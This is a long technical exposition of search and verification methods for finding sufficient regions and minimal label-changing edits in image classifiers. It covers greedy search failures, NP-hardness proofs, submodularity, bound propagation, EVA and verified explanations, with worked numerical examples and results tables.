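Swapping cells between two feature maps, as Goyal and colleagues do, allows even more combinations. To swap k cells, one chooses which k cells of the query image to replace and then which cell of the second image goes into each position. For two 7 by 7 maps, the number of possible sets of swaps is

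C(49, k) × 49! / (49 − k)!,

where C(49, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of 49. The table compares this with the number of tests in their greedy loop.

| Swaps | Possible sets of swaps | Greedy tests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,401 | 2,401 |
| 2 | 2.77 million | 4,802 |
| 3 | 2.04 billion | 7,203 |
| 4 | 1.08 trillion | 9,604 |
| 5 | 436 trillion | 12,005 |

Suppose the greedy loop changes a bird's label with five swaps. To prove that fewer would not have been enough, someone would have to test every set of one to four swaps. At 10,000 runs per second, roughly the speed implied by Goyal and colleagues' timings, this would take more than three years for one pair of photographs.

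The choice of fill multiplies all these numbers. With three possible fills, such as grey, blur and noise, the grid has about three times as many edits if every changed patch gets the same fill. If each patch can have a different fill, there are 4⁴⁹ possible edits, or about 3 × 10²⁹. For swaps, each additional photograph of the target class adds another 49 cells. If the fill can be any colour, there are about 840 billion ways to change just one pixel of a 224 by 224 image.

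### How greedy search misses the smallest edit

Greedy search never undoes a step, so it can miss edits that work only in combination. Suppose three edits, P, Q and R, raise the score of the target class by the amounts below, and the label changes when the rise reaches 4.

| Edits made | P | Q | R | P and Q | P and R | Q and R | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the score | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

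Greedy search starts with P because it has the largest effect by itself. Adding Q or R brings the rise to 3, and adding the last edit brings it to 5, so the search reports all three. It tests six of the seven possible combinations but never tests the smallest one that flips the classification, which is Q and R without P. Q and R might be the two halves of a wing marking that the classifier detects only when it is complete.

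Trying to remove each edit again at the end would help here, since the label stays changed without P. But this does not always give the smallest set. In the four-patch image, a search that has reached the sufficient region {1, 2} cannot drop either patch, even though {3} is a smaller sufficient region.

The error can also be much larger than one edit. Suppose the label changes once the score has risen by 40. Swapping any one of 40 cells raises the score by 1, while swapping two other cells raises it by 40 together but not at all separately. Greedy search swaps all 40 cells and never tries the pair.

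### Why no fast method is likely to solve every case

Even a cleverer search is unlikely to avoid these mistakes for every network and image without testing everything. In the paper that introduced sufficient subset training, Bassan and colleagues prove that a fast method for finding a smallest sufficient region would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The problem is even harder if the fill can vary.

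Their theorem concerns ReLU networks, a standard type in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It treats the search as a yes-or-no question of whether an image has a sufficient region with at most k features. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. The answer depends on which changes are allowed outside the region.

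With a fixed fill, the question is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a fast algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is the region itself, and checking it means counting its features and running the network once. An NP-complete problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast algorithm for it would prove that P = NP, meaning that every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find. Most researchers doubt that P = NP.

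If the rest of the image can take any values within a range, the question is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Even checking a proposed region is difficult, because it requires ruling out every fill that would change the label. Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if such checks took only a single step. Earlier proofs covered inputs of 0 and 1. Continuous pixel values have infinitely many possibilities, so Bassan and colleagues instead consider which of the network's units are active. For any one pattern of active units, the network is linear, and standard methods can determine whether any fill changes the label.

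With a random fill, the question is NPᴾᴾ-hard, meaning it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class NPᴾᴾ. PP is a class of problems that ask whether more than half of all possible random outcomes have some property, and NPᴾᴾ contains the problems that would be in NP if one could answer such questions in a single step. Sampling random fills gives an estimate of how often the label stays the same, but it cannot reliably determine whether the true probability meets the required one when the two are very close.

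The proof for a fixed fill starts from satisfiability, a classic NP-complete problem. Given a logical formula such as "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", one has to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Bassan and colleagues turn this into a question about an image:

1. Check whether the formula is true when all its variables are true. If it is, the problem is solved.
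2. Otherwise, build a network with one pixel per variable, where white means true and black means false. The network outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every pixel is white. ReLU units can imitate "and", "or" and "not", so building the network is fast.
3. Take the all-white image as the original and black as the fill. Ask whether there is a sufficient region with at most n − 1 of the n pixels.

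The classifier outputs 1 for the original image because every pixel is white. Keeping a region and blackening the rest makes the variables inside the region true and the others false. At least one pixel is now black, so the output is 1 only if the formula is true. A sufficient region of the required size therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. In the example, keeping only pixel a preserves the output 1, because the formula is true when a is true and b is false.

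Step 3 asks only whether anything less than the whole image is enough, so even this modest question is NP-complete.

Even finding a region close to the smallest is hard. Bassan and colleagues state that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to guarantee a region within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest with a fixed or random fill. For a range of values, guaranteeing a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. A small change to the construction above shows why approximation is hard with a fixed fill. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, an image has 10,000 white pixels, and the network outputs 1 if the formula is true for the first 100 pixels or if all 10,000 are white. If the formula has a solution, 100 pixels or fewer are enough; otherwise, all 10,000 are necessary. A method that always came within a factor of 99 would return at most 9,900 pixels when a solution exists, so the size of its region would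 show whether the formula has one. Adding more unused pixels can make the gap arbitrarily large.

### Monotonicity, submodularity and greedy guarantees

Greedy search does come with a guarantee for some kinds of score. Let g(S) be any number that measures how good a set of features S is. It is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it:

g(S with i) ≥ g(S).

It is submodular if a feature adds less, or at least no more, as the set grows. For any set S inside a larger set T, and any feature i outside T,

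g(S with i) − g(S) ≥ g(T with i) − g(T).

Economists would call this diminishing returns. If the inequality always points the other way, the score is supermodular.

If a score is monotone and submodular, and some group of k features would close the remaining gap to the threshold, then their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap alone, so greedy search always has a useful next step. For whole-number scores that start at zero, Laurence Wolsey proved in 1982 that greedy search returns at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times as many features as necessary, where m is the largest score of any single feature. In the example with 40 cells, m is 1, so greedy search would have found a smallest set if the score had been submodular. It returned 40 cells instead of two because the two cells raised the score far more together than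 separately.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) scores a region by the probability that the predicted label stays the same when only that region is fixed and the rest is filled at random. For explanations of single predictions, this score is neither monotone nor submodular.

One of their examples is a rule with two inputs that outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, like a classifier that gives a label when at least one of two patches is bright. In the photograph, patch 1 is dark and patch 2 is bright, and the random fill makes each hidden patch bright or dark with equal probability. If both patches are hidden, the classifier still gives the label with probability 3/4. If the dark patch stays visible, the probability falls to 1/2, so showing more of the real photograph makes the original label less likely. Similarly, randomising more of the photograph can make the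 label less likely to change. Randomising only the bright patch changes the label half the time, while randomising both patches changes it a quarter of the time.

The four-patch image shows that the score is neither submodular nor supermodular. If the random fill leaves each patch outside the region visible half the time, fixing the wing raises the probability of "bird" from 0.625 to 0.75, a gain of 0.125. The gain grows to 0.25 if the tail is already fixed, which violates submodularity, and shrinks to zero if the head is already fixed, which violates supermodularity.

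Without monotonicity, a search that removes features one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a photograph shows two lit lamps, and a classifier labels it "matching" when both are lit or both are dark. A random fill makes each hidden lamp dark independently with probability 0.9. The label is certain to stay the same if both lamps are fixed. That probability falls to 0.1 if only one is fixed, because the other usually goes dark, but it is 0.82 if neither is fixed. If the required probability is 0.8, the search cannot remove either lamp and returns both, even though the empty region would be enough. Sufficient Input Subsets can avoid this problem because it removes every feature before it starts putting them back, but it still follows only one order of removal.

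A sufficient region may contain a smaller sufficient region even if removing any single feature would make it insufficient. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal region for a neural network, even when the fill comes from a fixed dataset. They cite a 2022 result that establishes the same for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a region within any bounded factor of the smallest possible size, even if the dataset contains only one image.

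Requiring the label to stay the same under every permitted fill restores monotonicity, because fixing more features leaves fewer possible fills. A single pass that tries to remove each feature in turn then finds a subset-minimal region, provided there is a way to verify each removal.

Greedy search can have guarantees for explanations of a classifier's behaviour across a whole dataset that it lacks for explanations of single predictions. If we average over photographs in which each lamp is dark 90% of the time, the probability that the label survives is about 0.70 with no lamp fixed, 0.82 with one and 1 with both. Bassan and colleagues prove that such averages are always monotone. When features are independent, the averages are also supermodular for sufficient regions and submodular for flipping edits, which gives greedy search its guarantees.

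These guarantees are of limited use for photographs. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, and Bassan and colleagues give an example in which supermodularity fails for two correlated features. A single set of pixel positions for the whole dataset would also explain little when a bird appears in a different place in every picture.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems, however, concern worst cases. The network in the satisfiability proof encodes a logical puzzle, and the proof does not imply that a network trained on photographs is equally hard to search. Bassan and colleagues note that their limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics, methods that usually work but have no guarantee. *Unifying Formal Explanations* acknowledges that greedy algorithms often find good explanations in practice.

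The theorems also describe how the difficulty grows with the number of features, and they do not imply that the problem is infeasible on a 7 by 7 grid. If a photograph has a very small sufficient region under a fixed fill, an exhaustive search in order of size can find one and prove that none is smaller. At 1,000 runs per second, testing every region of up to three patches takes 20 seconds, up to five takes about 36 minutes, and up to ten takes about 125 days.

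The reply is right that many individual cases may be easy, but a heuristic's output does not show which ones. In the example with P, Q and R, the greedy search returned a valid flipping edit but gave no sign that a smaller one existed. Calling a region "the smallest" requires a proof for that image, or at least a statement of which regions the search covered.

### Search methods in 2026

Recent methods mostly look for an order of revealing regions that recovers the original label's score as early as possible. Greedy search is a common starting point. With 64 regions, it tests 64 candidates for the first place, 63 for the second and so on, for a total of 2,080. Many versions run the network twice per candidate, once with only the chosen regions visible and once with only those regions hidden, for about 4,160 runs.

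They combine the two outputs into one score,

F(S) = v(S) + v(D) − v(D without S),

which rewards regions that produce the label when visible and remove it when hidden. Several papers justified greedy search on this score by analogy with submodular functions. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that the analogy fails. F can be submodular only if each region always adds the same amount, whatever else is visible.

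One can see this from the formula. Adding region i to an empty set raises F by

v(i) − v(∅) + v(D) − v(D without i),

and adding it last, when all the others are already in the set, raises F by exactly the same amount. If gains can only shrink as the set grows, and the last gain equals the first, they cannot change in between. But then there are no interactions at all, and ranking the regions by their separate gains would be enough.

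*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) accepts that its greedy search has no guarantee. It uses the regions the search finds as a training signal for classifiers, describes the search only as "inspired" by submodular optimisation, and relies on how well the search performs in experiments.

Gu and colleagues designed PhaseWin to keep the quality of greedy search with less computation. In each phase, it tests all the remaining regions once and accepts the best. It sets aside regions whose gain is well below that of the best, retests the promising ones in small groups, and then accepts them or leaves them for a later phase. With fixed settings, the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of regions rather than to its square.

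They also prove that PhaseWin does nearly as well as greedy search, assuming that adding evidence never lowers the score and that the gains diminish in a suitable sense. The first assumption can fail in real photographs, as it did when Fong and colleagues found a small region that scored higher than the whole image. A result close to that of greedy search also may not be close to the best possible one.

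In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the weakness of the single step. Their method, TRACE, searches directly for a good set of eight regions out of 64. In each of five rounds, it draws 32 random sets, keeps the seven with the highest scores, and makes the regions in those sets more likely to appear in the next draw. It then returns the highest-scoring set from all the rounds. TRACE tests at most 160 of the about 4.4 billion possible sets, and Gu and colleagues state that the result is not a certified optimum.

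Random sets can find combinations that greedy search overlooks. Suppose two particular regions matter only together. A random set of eight contains both about 1.4% of the time, so 160 independent draws have about an 89% chance of including the pair at least once. The chance falls to about 19% for a group of three and below 2% for a group of four. Favouring regions from successful sets helps only after some draw has revealed part of the evidence, so it doesn't help find a group that has no effect until it is complete.

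Gu and colleagues estimate the chance of success differently, by assuming that 0.5% of all possible sets reach 80% of the best score. Under that assumption, 160 random draws have about a 55% chance of finding at least one such set, and the method's updates could raise this to about 88%. The strength of the updates is also assumed, so the estimate is of little use for judging any particular photograph.

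A second method, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and tests pairs of the most promising groups. Either method can supply the first regions, and greedy search then orders the rest. The table gives results for correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The insertion score is the average probability of the label as the regions appear one by one, so higher is better. CLIP models are trained to match images with text.

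| Method | CLIP ResNet-101: insertion score | CLIP ResNet-101: runs | ResNet-101: insertion score | ResNet-101: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.450 | – | 0.622 | – |
| PhaseWin | 0.569 | 1,790 | 0.804 | 1,750 |
| Greedy | 0.668 | 4,080 | 0.841 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 3,580 | 0.848 | 3,730 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 3,390 | 0.839 | 3,650 |

Greedy search clearly beats RISE, which does not search for an order. In three of the four comparisons, TRACE and CoPAIR improve on greedy search with fewer runs, so greedy search often does not find the best available order. PhaseWin uses less than half as many runs as greedy search, but on the CLIP network it scores about a tenth of a point lower, which is a larger loss than the "small metric gap" reported in its paper.

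TRACE and CoPAIR both did worse than plain greedy search when Gu and colleagues removed the regions in the same order instead of revealing them, as the label disappeared more slowly on both networks. This is not surprising, because both methods choose their first regions only by how well those regions produce the label when visible.

In tests on 100 photographs with another CLIP network, plain greedy search had an insertion score of about 0.839. Starting from eight random regions lowered the score to about 0.826, while starting from the eight regions TRACE chose raised it to 0.872, so the benefit comes from the choice of regions. Doubling the number of draws per round raised the score only to 0.873. TRACE may already have been close to the best sets, or more draws of the same kind may keep missing the same combinations.

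The regions TRACE chose also depended on how many it searched for. When it searched for four, they matched the first four of its eight-region set only 43% of the time. A greedy search cannot produce this mismatch, because each of its sets contains the previous one. If the best sets of different sizes really differ this much, no single ordering of the regions can give the best set at every size. But some of the mismatch may come from the random draws, and Gu and colleagues do not report how much two runs of the same size would differ.

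TRACE was also tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, using 270 questions about whether an object was present that the model had answered wrongly. Showing the model only the ten regions that TRACE selected, out of 64, corrected 94.4% of the answers and took about 165 model runs per question. Greedy search corrected 99.3% but took about 4,090 runs. It also counted as successful if the answer was correct at any point as regions were added, while TRACE had only one attempt.

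## Covering every small perturbation by mathematical bounds

We can prove that x² + 1 is always positive without trying every number. A similar argument can cover a whole set of edited images, so we don't have to run the classifier on each one. The set usually contains every image whose pixel values all lie within a chosen distance ε, the radius, of the original values. This set is infinite, but bounding the scores of all its images can take little more computation than running the network a few times.

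### Replacing numbers with intervals

Bound propagation replaces each pixel value with the interval of values it may take. It then calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each unit's output.

Suppose an image has two pixels, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, and a network has two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = ReLU(2p − q) and h₂ = ReLU(p + q).

The score for "bird" is 2h₁ and the score for "cat" is h₂, so the original image scores 2.6 for "bird" and 1.1 for "cat". With a radius of 0.1, p lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and q between 0.2 and 0.4. h₁ is smallest when p is smallest and q is largest, which gives 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. Its largest value is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. By the same reasoning, h₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.3. ReLU leaves these values unchanged because they are all positive. "Bird" therefore scores at least 2.0 and "cat" at most 1.3, so every image in the set gets the label "bird".

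With a radius of 0.2, the proof fails. "Bird" scores between 1.4 and 3.8, and "cat" between 0.7 and 1.5, so the intervals overlap. The label is still safe, because "bird" leads by 3p − 3q, which is at least 0.3. The intervals don't show this because each score is bounded separately, even though both depend on p. "Bird" can't drop to 1.4 while "cat" rises to 1.5, because the first requires p to be 0.6 and the second requires it to be 1.0.

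Tighter methods carry formulas such as 3p − 3q, rather than plain intervals, through the network. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, they enclose its bent graph between straight lines. Another remedy is branch and bound, which splits the set and bounds each part separately. If we split the range of p at 0.8, "bird" leads by at least 0.1 in the lower half and 0.7 in the upper half, which completes the proof.

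For images, splitting on whether a particular ReLU receives a positive or a negative input works better, as De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explain in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. With unlimited time, this procedure either proves that every image in the set gets the same label or finds a counterexample. But each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers, the programs that do these calculations, usually have a time limit and may stop without an answer.

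### Importance as a fall in an upper bound

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, used such bounds to score image regions. Their method, EVA, starts from a perturbation ball B, the set of all changes δ up to a chosen size. If c is the predicted class, the adversarial overlap is

AO(B) = max [ f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ) ],

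where the maximum runs over every change δ in B and every other class c′. A positive overlap means that some change in the ball flips the label. Calculating this maximum exactly is infeasible for most networks, so EVA uses an upper bound, U(B): the highest score that any other class could reach minus the lowest score that c could reach. The importance of region u is

EVA(u) = U(B) − U(B_u),

where B_u contains only the changes that leave u as it was. Occlusion changes a region and keeps the rest, whereas EVA keeps the region and lets everything else change.

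The table applies this to the two-pixel network with a radius of 0.2.

| Pixels that may change | Range for "bird" | Range for "cat" | Upper bound on the overlap | True overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Only q | 2.2 to 3.0 | 0.9 to 1.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Only p | 1.8 to 3.4 | 0.9 to 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

Keeping p fixed lowers the upper bound by 1.0, and keeping q fixed lowers it by 0.6, so EVA ranks p above q. The true overlap falls by 0.6 in both cases. Every bound in the table is correct, but the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the difference between the true values.

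The order can even reverse. Suppose the true overlap is 1, and it falls to 0.2 if region u stays fixed and to 0.9 if region v stays fixed, so u matters far more than v. Upper bounds of 3, 2.9 and 1.5 on these three values are all valid, but with them EVA gives u an importance of 0.1 and v an importance of 1.5.

Fel and colleagues describe EVA as the first explanation method guaranteed to cover its whole set of perturbations. Each bound does cover the whole set, but this does not guarantee that the pixel ranking is correct. They also prove that EVA ranks the pixels needed for the closest label-changing image above all others, but the proof uses the true maximum instead of the upper bound, so it does not apply to the scores EVA calculates. In a later paper, *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), who include a co-author of EVA, object that hybrid methods like EVA often lose the mathematical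 properties of formal explanations.

Exact values would not solve the redundancy problem either. In the four-patch image, suppose the edits are all 16 masks. The label is safe if patch 3 stays visible. Keeping only patch 1 or only patch 2 visible does not protect the label, because hiding the other three patches removes it. The wing and the tail would therefore get an importance of 0, the same as the sky.

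### EVA's results

Fel and colleagues tested EVA on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on VGG-16 for ImageNet. They cut each image into a 12 by 12 grid and scored the cells. The table gives the average score of the original label as cells disappear (deletion) or appear (insertion) in order of importance. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

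| Method | MNIST: deletion (lower is better) | MNIST: insertion (higher is better) | CIFAR-10: deletion | CIFAR-10: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | ImageNet: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.247 | 0.545 | 0.217 | 0.290 | 0.100 | 0.266 |
| RISE | 0.248 | 0.558 | 0.196 | 0.273 | 0.074 | 0.276 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.185 | 0.621 | 0.174 | 0.181 | 0.051 | 0.069 |
| Grad-CAM++ | – | – | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
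| EVA with sampling only | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.184 | 0.270 | – | – |
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.070 | 0.289 |

On MNIST, EVA had the best scores for both deletion and insertion. On CIFAR-10 it was best at deletion but behind Grad-CAM++ at insertion, and on ImageNet it was best at insertion but behind SmoothGrad at deletion. A third measure is the correlation between the importance of a group of cells and the fall in the score when they are hidden. Here EVA reached 0.43 on MNIST and 0.35 on CIFAR-10, ahead of every other method, but only 0.05 on ImageNet, where RISE reached 0.15. EVA's ImageNet correlation was the third highest, just behind that of Grad-CAM++, although Fel and colleagues describe it as second.

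The sampling-only version of EVA replaces the upper bound with the largest overlap found among random changes, so it has no guarantee. It did worse than full EVA on most measures, although its correlation on CIFAR-10 was higher (0.40 against 0.35). EVA's good results therefore seem to come partly from measuring overlap at all, and only partly from covering the whole ball. Sampling also took 11 to 15 times as long as using the bounds.

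The choice of bounds also affects the results. On MNIST, the average upper bound on the overlap was 4.58 with plain intervals and 1.55 with a combination of three methods, and the insertion score rose from 0.588 to 0.736. Fel and colleagues conclude that tighter bounds give better explanations. One method is an exception, since it lowered the average bound to 2.66 but did slightly worse than plain intervals on every measure.

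The ImageNet version doesn't provide a guaranteed bound. Calculating bounds through all of VGG-16 would have taken too much computation, so Fel and colleagues ran randomly changed images through the network up to the second-to-last layer and recorded the smallest and largest value of each of its 4,096 units. They then propagated these intervals through the rest of the network. An unsampled change could push a unit outside its interval, but the intervals also allow combinations of values that no image in the ball would produce. The result can therefore be above or below the true overlap.

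### Proving that a region is sufficient

The strictest kind of sufficient region keeps the label under every change within the radius outside it. A verifier can find such a region by freeing pixels, which means allowing their values to change:

1. Start with every pixel fixed at its original value.
2. Free one pixel and ask the verifier whether the label is safe under every allowed change to all the freed pixels.
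3. If the verifier proves that it is, leave the pixel free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Go on to the next pixel. When none are left, the fixed pixels form the region.

One pass over the pixels is enough if the verifier always returns an answer. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit takes 784 checks, and each may be slow.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shortens the checks by replacing the network with a smaller one, a step called abstraction. Merging units that behave similarly over the allowed changes produces the smaller network, which outputs intervals wide enough to contain the original network's scores. Any proof for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

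A failed check on the small network is harder to interpret, so Bassan and colleagues run the original network on the image that seems to change the label. If the label changes there too, the pixel has to stay fixed. If it doesn't, the merging caused the failure, so they separate some of the merged units and try again, a step called refinement. They start with 10% of the units and add another 10% each time, up to the full network.

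They compared this procedure with Anchors and Sufficient Input Subsets on 100 images from each of three datasets. The percentages show how often the region was provably sufficient, and the times are averages per image.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| Sufficient Input Subsets | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Freeing pixels, full network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
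| Freeing pixels, abstraction and refinement | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

Explaining a traffic sign took almost three hours with abstraction and about six and a half hours without it. The 100% follows from the procedure, which frees a pixel only after a proof. Anchors and Sufficient Input Subsets use random or fixed fills and were not designed to guarantee that a region withstands every small change, so their low percentages do not mean that they fail at what they were designed to do. The comparison still shows that a region can pass their tests without having that guarantee.

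### The order of removal and the radius

The size of a proved region depends on which pixels the procedure tries to free first. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues' regions averaged 153 pixels when they started with the pixels the network was least sensitive to, 176 when they used Shapley values, and 231 when they went through the image in order.

The two-pixel network shows how this happens. With plain intervals and a radius of 0.2, the verifier can prove that freeing either pixel alone is safe, but it can't prove that freeing both is safe. Freeing p first leaves the region {q}, and freeing q first leaves {p}. Neither pixel is necessary, since "bird" always leads by at least 0.3, so each region is subset-minimal only relative to what these bounds can prove.

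Even with a perfect verifier, the resulting region would be subset-minimal but not necessarily the smallest. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) also notes that the same image can have several such regions. Choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation was meant to show. Boumazouza and colleagues call this a circular dependency.

FAME tries to free many pixels at once, letting their values vary together. Checking each pixel separately would not justify this, because two pixels can be irrelevant alone but critical together, like patches 1 and 3 in the four-patch image. FAME uses linear bounds to calculate how much freeing each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead. Suppose the lead is at least 10 with every pixel fixed, and freeing three pixels could reduce it by at most 2, 3 and 7. Freeing the first two leaves a lead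 of at least 5, so both can be free together. Freeing all three could reduce the lead by as much as 12, so the bounds don't prove that the prediction would hold. After each round, FAME recalculates the bounds and looks for more pixels to free.

The radius affects the size of the region even more than the order does. In another of Bassan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the average region grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012. If the radius is so small that no change within it alters the label, the region is empty, which is correct but doesn't show which pixels matter.

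### Failed attacks and proofs

An adversarial attack looks for a counterexample by changing the image step by step in a direction that reduces the predicted class's lead. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that image. If it fails, a counterexample may still exist, as Fel and colleagues point out. The attack may have started in the wrong place, or stopped at an image that was only better than its neighbours.

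Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained networks to report their own regions, and those regions kept the label in 80% to 99% of attacks. A stronger attack might have broken more of them, so these percentages are upper limits on how often the regions withstand every allowed change.

FaVeX, a method by De Palma and colleagues, sorts pixels into three groups: those the verifier proves safe to free, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it cannot decide in time. When it tests a new pixel, it also lets the undecided ones change, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The proved region contains every pixel outside the safe group, but only the pixels with a counterexample are known to affect the classification in combination with the others.

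Their experiments show how often an attack can fail even though a counterexample exists. On three MNIST digits, one version of the search found counterexamples for an average of 151 pixels. The average rose to 196 with an added attack that started from the previous search's result and changed only the newly freed pixels. The total number of pixels in the region hardly changed, so the extra counterexamples came mostly from pixels that had been undecided.

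### The largest networks so far

Of these papers, De Palma and colleagues' proves a region for the largest network, a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. Its training was designed to make such proofs easier. They tested it on three images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 60 seconds per check.

| | MNIST (784 pixels) | CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) |
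|---|---|---|
| Standard method: pixels in the region | 452 | 731 |
| Standard method: pixels with a counterexample | 0 | 0 |
| Standard method: time per image | 4.0 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Three-group method: pixels in the region | 457 | 733 |
| Three-group method: pixels with a counterexample | 207 | 467 |
| Three-group method: time per image | 1.2 hours | 1.8 hours |

The regions are provably sufficient, but they cover more than half of each digit and about 71% of each photograph. Because the standard method found no counterexamples, nobody knows whether its regions are subset-minimal. De Palma and colleagues write that earlier methods could establish subset-minimality for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their own network has thousands of times more.

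FAME handled a small residual network (one in which some connections skip layers) with a few thousand ReLUs, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. It took about 32 minutes per CIFAR-10 image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving more than half fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, which adds another round of freeing. An extra round cannot reduce the number freed on the same images, so the lower average probably comes from a different set of images.

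*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that branch and bound can completely verify larger networks than older exact solvers could. Still, the networks in all these experiments classify digits, traffic signs and 32 by 32 pixel photographs. EVA had to use sampling instead for VGG-16, an ImageNet network from 2014.

### Which changes the guarantee covers

A proved region is guaranteed only for one image and one radius. In Bassan and colleagues' experiments, the radius was 0.01 for digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 guarantee covers no ordinary 8-bit image except the original, because any other would differ from it by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, in at least one pixel value.

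De Palma and colleagues used a much larger radius of 16/255 for CIFAR-10, which lets each colour value move by about 6% of its range. That covers faint noise and slight changes in brightness, but not painting a bird grey or replacing it with the leaves behind it, since either would change many pixels by far more than 6%. The proof therefore cannot show what the network would do if the bird were absent.

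Increasing the radius to include such edits would make the explanation much less useful. At a radius of 1, the area around a region could become anything, including a large, clear image of a cat. To keep the label "bird" in every such image, the region would probably have to include most of the photograph. The bounds would also be too loose to prove much.

A guarantee for small changes also does not carry over to large ones. The MNIST network that Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained to resist attacks usually changed its label under black fill, and even a proof that its regions withstood every small change would not have ruled that out.

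## Why an edited image can mislead the explanation

Even if a computer could test every mask on a photograph and find the smallest edit that changes the classifier's label, the explanation could still be wrong about how the photograph's content affects the label.

### A grey square in the corner

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn as "dog". We divide the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. The dog covers six patches, and any one of them is enough for the label. The top right patch shows grass, and replacing it with sky, a fence or a second dog doesn't change the label. But many envelopes in the training data had a plain postage mark in that corner, so the classifier labels any picture with a flat grey square there as "envelope".

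We test all 2⁴⁹ masks with grey fill. Hiding the corner changes the label, while an edit that leaves the corner visible has to hide all six dog patches to change it. The search therefore correctly finds that hiding the corner is the smallest edit that changes the label. The table compares this result with the result for a fill that has no effect of its own.

| | Grey fill | Fill with no effect of its own |
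|---|---|---|
| Smallest flipping edit | The corner | All six dog patches |
| Smallest sufficient region | The corner and any one dog patch | Any one dog patch |
| Occlusion score of the corner | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the corner | 6/7 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each dog patch | 1/42 | 1/6 |

When hidden patches are filled with grey, revealing the corner restores the label "dog" in six sevenths of all orders. It fails only when the corner is revealed before any of the six dog patches. The corner therefore gets almost all the credit for the label, even though the dog is elsewhere in the image.

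The edit claim is true, because the grey column correctly reports the classifier's outputs. The content claim, that the decision would have been different if that corner of the lawn had been different, is false. Only a very weak form of the computation claim is true, because the changed label proves that the network's output depends on the corner, but not that the grass there counts in favour of "dog".

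A more thorough search cannot correct this, since the search was already complete. Adding more fills may even make it worse, because the smallest flipping edit then comes from whichever fill disrupts the classifier most. The problem is that the grey square makes the image off-distribution, so unlike the training images that the output may be a poor guide to the classifier's normal behaviour.

### Mazes and crossword puzzles

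In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues measured how much real networks are affected by the way an edit represents missing content, rather than by the loss of that content. They call the resulting errors missingness bias. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, covering the patches with black for a ResNet-50 and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer.

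ResNet-50 originally spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. Blacking out a random half of the patches shifted the predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. When a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the old ones. Hiding the least relevant patches first also changed many labels. In one example, ResNet-50 failed to recognise a flatworm whether the mask hid the most relevant patches, the least relevant ones or a random selection.

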